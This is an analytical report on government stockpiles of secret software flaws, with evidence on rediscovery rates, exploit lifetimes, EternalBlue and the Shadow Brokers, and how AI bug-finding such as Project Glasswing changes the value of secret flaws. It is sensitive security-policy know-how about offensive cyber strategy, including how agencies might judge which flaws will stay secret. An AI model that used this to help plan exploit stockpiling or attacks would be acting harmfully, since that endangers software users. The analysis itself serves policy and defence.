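The only official count seems to be for fiscal year 2023. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws that year. Of these, 29 were first submissions, and the other ten had come up in earlier years, when the board decided to keep them secret. The office doesn't know how many of the 39 have been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

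The document doesn't include the number of flaws kept, and without that number the figure of 39 is nearly useless for judging either the process or the stock. The figure is consistent with very different rates of disclosure. If the government kept three new flaws in 2023, it disclosed 29 out of 32, or 91 per cent. That is the same share that the NSA said in 2015 it had historically disclosed of the flaws that went through its review. If the government kept 100, it disclosed 22 per cent.

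Even a true rate of 91 per cent would be hard to interpret, because the government could be disclosing many minor flaws and keeping a few excellent ones. The rate also depends on when flaws are counted, since an agency can use one for five years and disclose it once it is no longer needed. The ten reconsidered flaws in the 2023 count may be examples of this, but the government hasn't explained why the board changed its mind. If the board did so because it found other hackers using the flaws, that would be useful evidence about how often two parties find the same flaw.

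Some members of Congress know more, because the U.S. Code requires that the intelligence committees get a classified annual report with the number of flaws submitted, the number disclosed and the number excluded from review in each category. From these figures they can estimate how many new flaws the government keeps each year. Since 2022 the law has also required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the report's unclassified appendix, but Senator Ron Wyden was the one who published the 2023 appendix. His office told Zero Day that even the classified reports don't allow proper oversight.

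The best-known outside estimate, by Healey, is that the stock was "probably in the dozens" in 2016. He started with a leaked NSA budget of $25.1 million for buying flaws, which would pay for about 250 at $100,000 each. If the NSA disclosed 91 per cent of those, it kept about 25. Healey assumed that the NSA found about 25 more itself and that other agencies bought about another 25, which makes 75 a year. Using prices he considered more realistic, up to $1 million for the best flaws, he got only 15 a year.

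He thought the number had fallen to single digits per year after the White House took over in 2014. His main evidence was a leak to Bloomberg, according to which the White House had reviewed about 100 flaws in one year and kept about two for offensive use. He also noted that researchers caught only around 50 zero-days in use worldwide in 2015, fewer than he would expect if several states were each adding dozens or hundreds to their stocks every year.

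To estimate the total stock from yearly additions, Healey assumed that agencies use up about half their flaws each year, that others discover a quarter, and that half of any unused flaws become unusable within about a year. Under these assumptions, he found it hard to reach a total above 50 or 60. He had high confidence in his estimate of single-digit yearly additions and moderate confidence in the total.

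The estimated size of a stock depends heavily on how long flaws are assumed to last. A stock of steady size roughly equals the number of flaws added each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. A half-life of twelve months means an average life of about 1.4 years, so adding 36 flaws a year would produce a stock of about 52, which is close to Healey's ceiling. But Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of flaws from a private seller, which generally lasted seven years or more. At seven years, the same 36 a year would produce a stock of about 250. Seven years is probably too long for flaws that an agency uses heavily, because each use risks exposing them. Still, the stock before 2014 could have been in the low hundreds even if nobody lied about the 91 per cent.

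Healey also counted only zero-days in American and allied products. He left out flaws in foreign equipment and weapons, as well as exploits for flaws that are already public. An agency's working arsenal is therefore larger than his figure, perhaps much larger.

The estimate is now ten years old, and nobody outside the government can say whether "dozens" is still right. In early 2025 Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process.

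### What the Shadow Brokers leak revealed

The Shadow Brokers gave outsiders their best chance to compare such estimates with the NSA's actual tools. Their first release, in August 2016, contained 15 exploits, several for previously unknown flaws in firewalls made by American companies. The tools dated from 2013, and in three years nobody else had publicly reported the flaws. They released EternalBlue in April 2017. Gaudion notes that the government has never officially admitted to making it. Microsoft and others have concluded that it came from the NSA.

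The April release doesn't refute Healey's estimate, though he had written that a much larger leak might make him raise it. Microsoft listed a dozen Windows exploits in the release. Four used flaws that Microsoft had patched only a month before, and several others used flaws patched in 2014 or earlier, some as early as 2008. So the NSA had kept exploits for long-public flaws alongside its secret ones, as Joyce's talk would suggest. But the Shadow Brokers chose what to publish, and no outsider knows what share of the NSA's stock they had.

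The leak counts against one of the usual defences of keeping flaws secret, that the agency can watch for signs that someone else has them. Reuters reported that the NSA had known for three years that the firewall tools were outside its control. It had set its sensors to detect anyone else using them, detected nobody, and didn't warn the manufacturers. Healey wrote in 2016 that this might as easily be a successful plan as a failure. That view is harder to defend after what followed. Monitoring may catch a rival who quietly uses a flaw, but it's little help when a thief publishes the exploit and every attacker gets it on the same day.

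According to the Washington Post, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploits after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak. WannaCry and NotPetya used EternalBlue to spread among computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been unpatched, though certainly some.

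WannaCry is also a rough natural experiment in uplift. Its North Korean makers got a top agency's exploit for free, and their program infected more than 200,000 computers within days. But they had left an off switch in the code, which a British researcher triggered by registering a web address, and they collected only about $140,000 in ransom. The exploit helped the program spread widely but didn't improve the rest of the operation. A gang that gets an excellent exploit from a model could likewise do a great deal of damage without making much profit.

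Outsiders learned a fair amount about the NSA's methods from the tools. The agency had packaged its exploits in a program that let an operator launch them without understanding how each one worked. Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Budapest found scripts that searched a newly hacked computer for traces of dozens of other hacking groups, so that the operator could withdraw or ask for help. A test of exploit-writing would not measure that kind of caution.

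But the leaked tools were finished products, and years old. The leak didn't show how many people had worked on each exploit, how long they took, or how many attempts they abandoned, and an assessor would need those numbers to work out what a model adds. For example, a model that turns the EternalBlue flaw into a reliable tool in a day saves the NSA a little labour if a good team there needed two weeks, but if the team needed a year, the model would let the agency do things it had never had the staff for.

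## How often someone else finds the same flaw

Heartbleed, the flaw that Bloomberg accused the NSA of keeping secret, was in the encryption software OpenSSL for about two years before anyone reported it. In 2014, a group at Google and another at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other. Security researchers call it *rediscovery*, or a *bug collision*, when someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows about.

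If other people rarely find the flaws an agency keeps secret, the agency may know about them many years before outsiders do. If others usually find them within months, someone with no security clearance can catch up by waiting. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the officials who run the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would rarely vote to disclose flaws, even when acting in good faith, if rediscovery were rare enough and flaws lasted long enough.

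### Counting duplicate reports

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) gives an early estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered. Ozment was answering *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), in which Rescorla doubted that finding and patching flaws did much good in the long run. That doubt depends on rediscovery being very rare, since a flaw that nobody else would ever find does no harm until someone announces it. Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited more than one finder. They made up just under 8 per cent of the total, but there were only 14 of them, and some of the people who shared credit may have been working together.

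Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the same idea on a larger scale. They went through the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and counted the flaws that at least two parties had reported independently. The paper's first version, in July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was that high, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or face closer scrutiny.

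Within days, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but many of those duplicates came from one person reporting twice or from Google's own *fuzzers*, programs that feed software junk data until it crashes. They had also applied their rates to Healey's estimate of the NSA's stock and concluded that other people's rediscoveries of American secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew that claim because nobody outside the agencies knows whether the flaws spies keep resemble the ones people report to Google.

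The revised version, from October 2017, covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. Of these, 340 (12.7 per cent) had a duplicate report. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5 per cent, but its records are incomplete and list only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers. Herr and colleagues also counted a flaw as a duplicate when both an outsider and Google's fuzzers had found it, which is reasonable because attackers can run fuzzers too.

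The 12.7 per cent covers only the time between the first report of a flaw and its patch, because nobody has much reason to report the flaw again after the patch is published. It therefore isn't really a yearly rate, though people compare it with yearly rates. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month. If the companies had left the flaws unpatched for years, as happens when an agency keeps one secret, more people would presumably have found them.

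Other biases push the figure up. People who report flaws for money or credit tend to search the same popular programs, often with the same tools, and may find easier flaws than an agency would. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that the most serious flaws reported to it had duplicates 16.9 per cent of the time, and those one grade lower 28.1 per cent.

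### A private collection of exploits

Agencies would learn more from a study of flaws that somebody had deliberately kept secret. Ablon and Bogart (2017) did such a study at RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using exploits from a private research group they call BUSBY. Governments used many of the group's products, and some of its staff had worked for states. The collection had 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, not counting 20 or 30 that were too sensitive to share. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching for signs that someone else had made it public. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who posted it had mistaken it for an ordinary bug.

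By the end of the 14 years, other people had found and published about 40 per cent of the flaws. To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checks its stock every twelve months and removes the exploits whose flaws have been published. In the median year, it would remove 5.76 per cent of its stock. If it checked every 90 days instead, the figure would be 0.87 per cent.

They also estimated lifetimes, using the 127 exploits with good enough dates. The average was 6.9 years, which is the source of the seven-year figure that Zero Day compared with Healey's much shorter one. But a quarter of the exploits lasted 18 months or less, half lasted about five years or less, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Of the nine exploits that the group had bought from outsiders, seven became public, after 17 months on average, perhaps because other people had known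 about those flaws from the start.

The group's records also include one of the numbers missing from the Shadow Brokers leak, the time developers took to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The median was 22 days, but one exploit in ten took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. The records don't show how long the developers had spent finding each flaw.

### How long a secret lasts

The usual explanation for the gap between 5.7 and 12.7 per cent is that the two teams studied different flaws and searchers. Exploit developers want flaws that work reliably in an operation, and they often read code by hand to find ones that fuzzers miss. One researcher told Ablon and Bogart, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans."

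But some of the gap seems to come from how Ablon and Bogart counted. Their 5.76 per cent is a share of a stock that includes flaws in abandoned products, flaws that programmers had removed without noticing, and flaws whose status the analysts couldn't determine. Ablon and Bogart left all of these out when they estimated lifetimes. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5 per cent of the surviving flaws become public each year. That is more than twice their 5.76 per cent and close to the rate in *Taking Stock*, although the closeness is partly luck because the two numbers measure different things.

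The difference adds up over time. If a flaw has a chance p of being rediscovered each year, the share of a stockpile of flaws still secret after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart's headline) | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 17% (within their withdrawn range) | 83% | 39% | 16% |
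| Survival estimated from the 127 exploits | 79% | 50% | 20% |

The bottom row fits the 12.7 per cent line much better than the 5.7 per cent line, even though the 5.7 per cent figure comes from the same study. The row's ten-year figure is very uncertain because only a handful of the exploits were old enough to inform it. Half of these exploits were public after five years, which anyone citing 5.7 per cent as evidence that flaws stay secret for long would need to explain.

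If the yearly rate is 12.7 per cent, a flaw has about an even chance of staying secret for five years, so the NSA didn't need unusual luck to keep EternalBlue that long. Keeping a whole stock secret is much harder. An agency with 50 flaws, near Healey's ceiling, would have about six found by others each year. Even at 5.7 per cent, about three would be found, and the chance of a year with none found would be only 5 per cent.

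The formula assumes that every flaw runs the same risk. Suppose that half of a stock consists of easy flaws, with a 25 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, and the other half of hard ones, with a 2 per cent chance. Using the average first-year risk of 13.5 per cent, the formula would leave 23 per cent of the stock after ten years, but 44 per cent would actually survive, nearly all of them hard flaws. The private collection shows some sign of this, since about a fifth of the 127 exploits died in their first year and about a tenth of the remainder in their second. An agency's oldest flaws are therefore probably the ones that outsiders are least likely to find soon. It would be useful to recognise such flaws in advance, but Ablon and Bogart found that neither the type of flaw nor the operating system made a statistically significant difference to how long an exploit lasted. With only 63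 deaths to study, they could have missed a real difference.

Both studies count flaws that someone published or reported. An agency also has to worry that a rival will find the same flaw and keep it secret, and there is no public data on that. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two secret stocks of flaws but could get only one. Two agencies' stocks might overlap more than an agency's and a bounty hunter's, because agencies use similar methods, or less, because a team that already has a few good flaws in a product tends to stop looking for more. An agency gets evidence of overlap that outsiders can't when it catches a rival using a flaw from its own stock.

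### Estimating how many flaws there are

Researchers can also use the overlap between searchers' findings to estimate how many flaws a program contains, including those nobody has found. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) gives the example of catching some frogs, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

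Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and a second team finds 80, of which 8 were on the first team's list. The second team has found 8 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the program, its 80 are 8 per cent of the total, so the program has about 1,000. In general, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws the two teams found and m is the number both found. Geer recommends a slightly corrected formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 908 in this example.

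This method works only if all flaws are equally easy to find and the software doesn't change between searches, but flaws vary enormously in how hard they are to find, and programmers keep rewriting the software. The estimate is also far too low when both teams look in the same places, and far too high when they look in mostly different ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, but both teams search only the part that handles images, which has 200. If they find 100 and 80 of those, they will have about 40 in common, and the formula will give 200 for the whole program. If they instead find 100 and 80 flaws in mostly different parts, with only one in common, it will give 8,000.

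People searching for flaws do look in the same places. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that once somebody publishes a flaw, many others search that part of the code. Twenty-four of the private group's exploits used flaws close to ones that other people had published, and 13 of those were dead by 2016. Ozment's *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* argues that most mathematical models of how people discover flaws are unsound, particularly because they assume that people find flaws independently.

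### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers have disagreed for years about how many flaws remain in ordinary software. In 2014 Schneier argued that they are plentiful, and Geer that they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market in them. Ozment's 2005 work gave some support to Geer's view, because he found signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was running down. He and Stuart Schechter then repeated the analysis with more data and found that the depletion started later and went more slowly than he had thought.

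If flaws are dense, telling a company about one of them protects its customers very little, because attackers can find another. That is a reason to keep flaws secret, but an agency can also find another, so it loses little by disclosing. If flaws are sparse, each repair deprives attackers of something valuable, and rivals searching the same small pool are more likely to find the agency's flaws. Both points favour disclosure, but the agency then gives up a flaw it may struggle to replace.

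The density of flaws in software doesn't by itself settle what an agency should do. It matters more whether the people the agency worries about are likely to find the same flaws. Low overlap between the flaws that different people find is also poor evidence about density because, as Ablon and Bogart point out, it could mean that flaws are very numerous or just very hard to find.

Both sides may be partly right. A program could contain thousands of flaws, but the usual methods might find only a few dozen of them. Searchers would then keep finding the same few dozen and miss the rest. That would explain why Chrome's records have so many duplicates and why exploit developers don't worry much about bug bounties.

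On this view, the rediscovery rate depends on who is searching and how, as well as on the software. In Herr and colleagues' data, it was near zero in 2009, when Chrome was new and few people were examining it, and reached 16.3 per cent in the highest year. In both 2017 studies, people searched with the help of fuzzers, so the rates reflect how flaws were found at that time. An AI model that can find flaws people used to miss could lead to earlier rediscovery of the flaws that had stayed secret longest.

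## What AI bug-finding does to the worth of secret flaws

Since April 2026, AI models have found thousands of flaws in ordinary software. The best-documented effort is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets organisations that maintain important software use Claude Mythos Preview to search it for flaws before attackers get equally capable models. The project started with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more. Any flaw they repair could be one that an intelligence agency was keeping secret for its own use.

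After a month, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic sells Mythos, so evidence from outside the company is useful. For an investigation that Techdirt republished in August, ProPublica reporters viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting from May. An engineer asked whether Mythos had lived up to the hype, and a manager said yes. One slide listed 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs that the model had found in April in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software.

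### Found, confirmed, fixed and exploited

Anthropic's own search of open-source software is the only part of Glasswing that outsiders can follow in any detail. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the published figures, notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their products without saying which flaws the model found. The table below combines Anthropic's open-source totals for 2 November with a count from a week later. The totals appear in both KIberblick and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the later count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws.

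| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models flagged | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |
| Entries in the public catalogue of flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic | 442 |
| Of those, known to have been used in attacks | 2 |

Reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, but they checked only a sixth of the total. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if it duplicates another or if the maintainers decline to fix it. Many reports reached maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' own request, because people can't check findings as fast as the models produce them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls human checking the bottleneck.

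The models also exaggerate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos. After hours of checking, he was left with one, which was of low severity. An agency choosing which flaws to keep secret would have to do the same checking.

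Sources disagree about how many of the flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck counts the 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and calls the result a "staggering failure". KIberblick prefers to count the 629 for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. That number is better for judging what happens to a secret stock, because a patch ruins an exploit even if the ledger doesn't mark the flaw as fixed. The 629 are only 12 per cent of the 5,087 reported flaws, but nearly 3,000 of the reports appeared in Anthropic's records after early September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

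VulnCheck takes the two exploited flaws as a sign that Anthropic oversold the danger. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from a VulnCheck researcher, who says AI has so far helped people find flaws more than it has helped them attack. The figures fit that view, but they don't measure how useful the flaws would have been to an attacker who found them first. This is because Anthropic tells maintainers about flaws before it tells the public, and the counts leave out undetected attacks.

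Disclosures across all software have also risen. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026) in *Bugmageddon?*. They also note that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time.

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, is the most useful study of what attackers did with these discoveries. Greig (2026) reports its main numbers in *Google*, an article for The Record. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed flaws, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate of exploitation therefore rose by about two-thirds, so exploitation is growing more slowly than discovery.

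Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that about half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's study allow remote code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine from a distance. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, adds that other flaws are less likely to allow it. Agencies prize flaws that allow remote code execution, so AI may be depleting the most valuable part of their stocks. Part of the difference between AI-discovered and other flaws may be that people point their models at the parts of a program where remote code execution flaws occur.

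### Faster rediscovery

According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, because a bug that one model can find is increasingly one that another can find too. Anthropic is well placed to see this but doesn't say how often rediscovery happens.

Anthropic's public ledger listed two duplicates in early September and about 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. That may be partly right, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so much of the increase could come from duplicates that were recorded late. Some duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice. Herr and Schneier had to correct their 2017 study after trusting the same kind of label.

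Garrity's September analysis gives a smaller but cleaner figure of 18 flaws in the ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is under 1 per cent of the 2,736 entries at the time, or about 9 per cent of the 202 marked as fixed. The count covers only the first months of the project and leaves out every case in which a second finder kept quiet.

So nobody outside the agencies and AI companies can estimate the new rate well. The survival formula can at least show how much depends on it. In the next table, the first row uses the 12.7 per cent from Herr and colleagues' study, and the other rates are invented. The last column gives how many new flaws an agency would need each year to keep a stock of 50.

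| Share of flaws lost each year | Secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | New flaws needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 6 |
| 30% (illustration) | 70% | 49% | 17% | 15 |
| 50% (illustration) | 50% | 25% | 3% | 25 |
| 80% (illustration) | 20% | 4% | under 0.1% | 40 |

If a secret flaw had a 50 per cent chance of being exposed each year, the NSA would have had about a 3 per cent chance of keeping EternalBlue secret for five years. An agency facing those odds would have to use its secret flaws quickly.

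AI bug-finding won't devalue all secret flaws equally. If defenders all search with a few similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. An agency can therefore judge whether a flaw is likely to last by checking whether the best available model finds it, a test that Ablon and Bogart lacked when they looked for signs that an exploit would last. A flaw that the model finds easily probably has months left, while one that it misses in repeated searches may last longer, at least until the next model comes out.

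An agency can also measure the damage to its own stock of secret flaws. Suppose it held ten Firefox flaws before Mozilla's search and three of them stopped working in version 150. The agency could estimate that Mozilla found 30 per cent of flaws like its own, although a sample of ten makes the estimate very rough. Outsiders know about the 271 repairs but have no secret list to compare them with.

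### Faster patching

Until recently, an agency could often count on using a secret flaw for a few more weeks or months after someone else reported it. By convention, a researcher gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The best-known version is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero publishes technical details 30 days after the patch.

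Disclosure periods are getting shorter. Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027. It will also wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before sharing full technical details. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline stays at seven days. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

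A shorter deadline hurts an agency only if the maker meets it and customers install the patch. If the maker misses it, the researcher publishes and every attacker learns about a flaw they can still exploit. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported, so the average is a poor guide to how long the slow ones take.

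Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google study, told The Record that hackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to look for zero-days. Google attributes this year's rise in exploitation to fast attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". A criminal group that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours has less need for secret flaws if its victims are slow to update.

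Many victims will be slow to install patches. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found. Few organisations could afford that. In one week in mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA itself, and reports linked them to rushed patching. After such an outage, an organisation may well test the next patch for longer before installing it.

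### Cheaper replacement

An agency can use the same models that expose its secret flaws to find replacements. In the table, an agency that loses half its flaws each year needs about four times as many new ones as an agency that loses 12.7 per cent. If a model cuts the cost of finding a flaw and building a reliable exploit to a quarter, the agency spends about as much as before. Glasswing's partners reported more than a tenfold gain in finding bugs, but these were bugs of all kinds in their own code. An agency often has to work without the source code and can use only a few of the bugs it finds. It then has to test each exploit on the software versions its targets run.

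Attackers outside government can also use AI to replenish their stocks of secret flaws. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported that the company had, for the first time, seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. One case doesn't show how common such exploits are, but it does mean that a baseline that assumes only states have zero-days is out of date.

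### Flaws in systems nobody patches

A flaw can stay useful after it stops being secret. One in an old factory controller may work for decades after everyone knows about it, while one in a browser that updates itself may become useless within days of a patch. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns of growing risk from systems that their makers no longer support, in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Anthropic's new deadlines have an exception for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

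As flaws in modern software become unusable sooner, those in neglected equipment will make up more of what an agency can rely on. They may even last longer than they used to, because overworked defenders attend to newer systems first. But once an AI model can find a flaw in a neglected controller and write the exploit, the agency will no longer have that flaw to itself. Criminals can use it too, and a rival state can use it against the same kind of controller in the agency's own country.

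### Will governments run out of exploits?

The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks secret flaws might run short. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes his analysis, in which technology companies could use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, before anyone turns them into weapons. Police and spies took up hacking because encryption kept them from reading suspects' messages, and they depend on a market that needs a supply of undiscovered bugs.

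Green's argument is strongest for phones and browsers, whose makers have money, good models and a way to send updates to nearly every customer. If a program has a limited number of exploitable flaws and its maker searches with the same tools as everyone else, the supply should eventually run down. The Firefox results don't yet show that happening. The 271 flaws found could be nearly all of them or a small share of thousands. A better test would be to search a later version just as thoroughly with a stronger model and see whether it finds far fewer.

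There is also a good case that the leading agencies will gain more than anyone. Under the June executive order, they can see some models before most customers do, and they have the computers to run them. They know which machines their targets use, so they can search the software on those machines first, whereas a defender has to search everything. Their operators can also use a new exploit the day it works. A flaw that lasts only three months is worth much more to a team that can get in, plant a lasting foothold and switch to stolen passwords within a week than to a slower one.

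Both arguments can be right about different agencies. A police force that buys a finished tool to unlock phones depends on flaws in the best-maintained products and has few alternatives when the tool stops working. The NSA can instead attack a router, a supplier or an administrator's account. If exploits for well-maintained products become scarce, the gap between the top agencies and everyone else who hacks for a government will probably widen.

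### Sorting thousands of flaws

The American process for deciding which flaws to keep secret was built to handle far fewer of them. Healey and Daniel argue that the government has to move beyond it because many more flaws are coming. Daniel knows the process from the inside because he was Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. They recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the software's makers.

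The board's monthly meetings and annual reviews would be too slow for that. An agency with a model like Mythos might have more candidates in a day than the 39 flaws the government disclosed in all of fiscal year 2023. If half of all secret flaws were lost each year, half of those the board kept would be gone by their first annual review.

The board could disclose, without a meeting, any flaw that a widely available model can find, since rivals can find it too. It could then spend its time on the rest. This rule would work badly for equipment that nobody can patch, where disclosure mainly informs attackers.

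In July 2026 the Trump administration announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse meant to share flaws found by AI and get them patched. Hale (2026), in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes its aim as centralising the finding and fixing of flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but said the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

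Glasswing's record supports both halves of that verdict. The people who check reports and write patches are scarce, and another office to collect reports doesn't supply more of them. But a maintainer or hospital facing thousands of flaws badly needs to know which few of them attackers are likely to use, and the government may know that from its own hackers and from watching other countries' hackers.

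In *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, Schlangen (2026) asks who decides when to tell the affected company about a flaw. If the government receives reports before the company has a patch, its agencies could exploit the flaws in the meantime, as China's Ministry of State Security may do with flaws that must be reported under Chinese law. Companies that suspected this would have a reason to report less to Gold Eagle.

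### Which agency knowledge keeps its value

Knowing about a particular flaw is becoming weaker evidence of expertise, because a model may soon find a flaw that only the NSA has known about for years. If a model under test finds a flaw from the agency's stock, that still shows the model can do work the agency thought worth keeping secret. But the flaw must still be secret at the time of the test, or the agency can't rule out that the model learned the answer from the public record. As its flaws become public, the agency therefore has fewer to test models with, as well as fewer to use in attacks.

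Experience in judging which flaws are worth having should keep its value longer. Someone has to pick out, from nearly 38,000 candidates, the ones that work reliably on machines that matter, and neither Claude's severity ratings nor a count of findings is a good guide to that. Agencies have made these choices for decades, and their records of abandoned exploits and failed operations would be valuable for judging what a model adds.

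Knowledge of targets also keeps its value, and may become more valuable. When flaws are plentiful, an attacker gets further by knowing which ministry still runs an unsupported mail server, or who has the password to a power company's control room. The same goes for tradecraft, since attackers don't learn how to stay in a network for a year by getting more exploits. An assessor who wants to know how much AI helps a state's hackers should therefore spend less time counting the zero-days a model finds and more time examining whether it can choose a target and stay hidden there.

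## What exploit prices say about the difficulty of hacking

Governments buy some of their exploits from private sellers, and some of the prices are public. If breaking into an iPhone takes a team of experts a year, the exploit should cost more than one that takes a student a weekend. An AI model that made the work much easier should then push the price down. Prices are appealing evidence because buyers pay for attacks that work on real products, but they also change for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and most of the famous ones are offers that may never have been paid.

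### How the trade works

A researcher who has built an exploit can sell it to an agency, sell it through a broker, or report the flaw to the software's maker for a bounty. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, puts brokers' commissions at roughly 15 to 17 per cent. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that people get confused about prices because they treat four different products as one: a flaw, a single exploit, a full chain and lasting access to a target.

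Buyers usually can't examine an exploit before buying it. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026), who runs the offensive security research firm Margin Research, compares the trade to a customer who says "bring me a rock" without specifying which rock. The seller finds one and polishes it, but it may lose its value while the customer decides.

Paying in stages spreads that risk. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash software for $45,000, paying half up front and a quarter in each of two later months. The sale was non-exclusive, so the researcher could sell the same exploit to others. Hacking Team also bought exclusive exploits and haggled over their prices, getting one for Windows down from $150,000 to $95,000.

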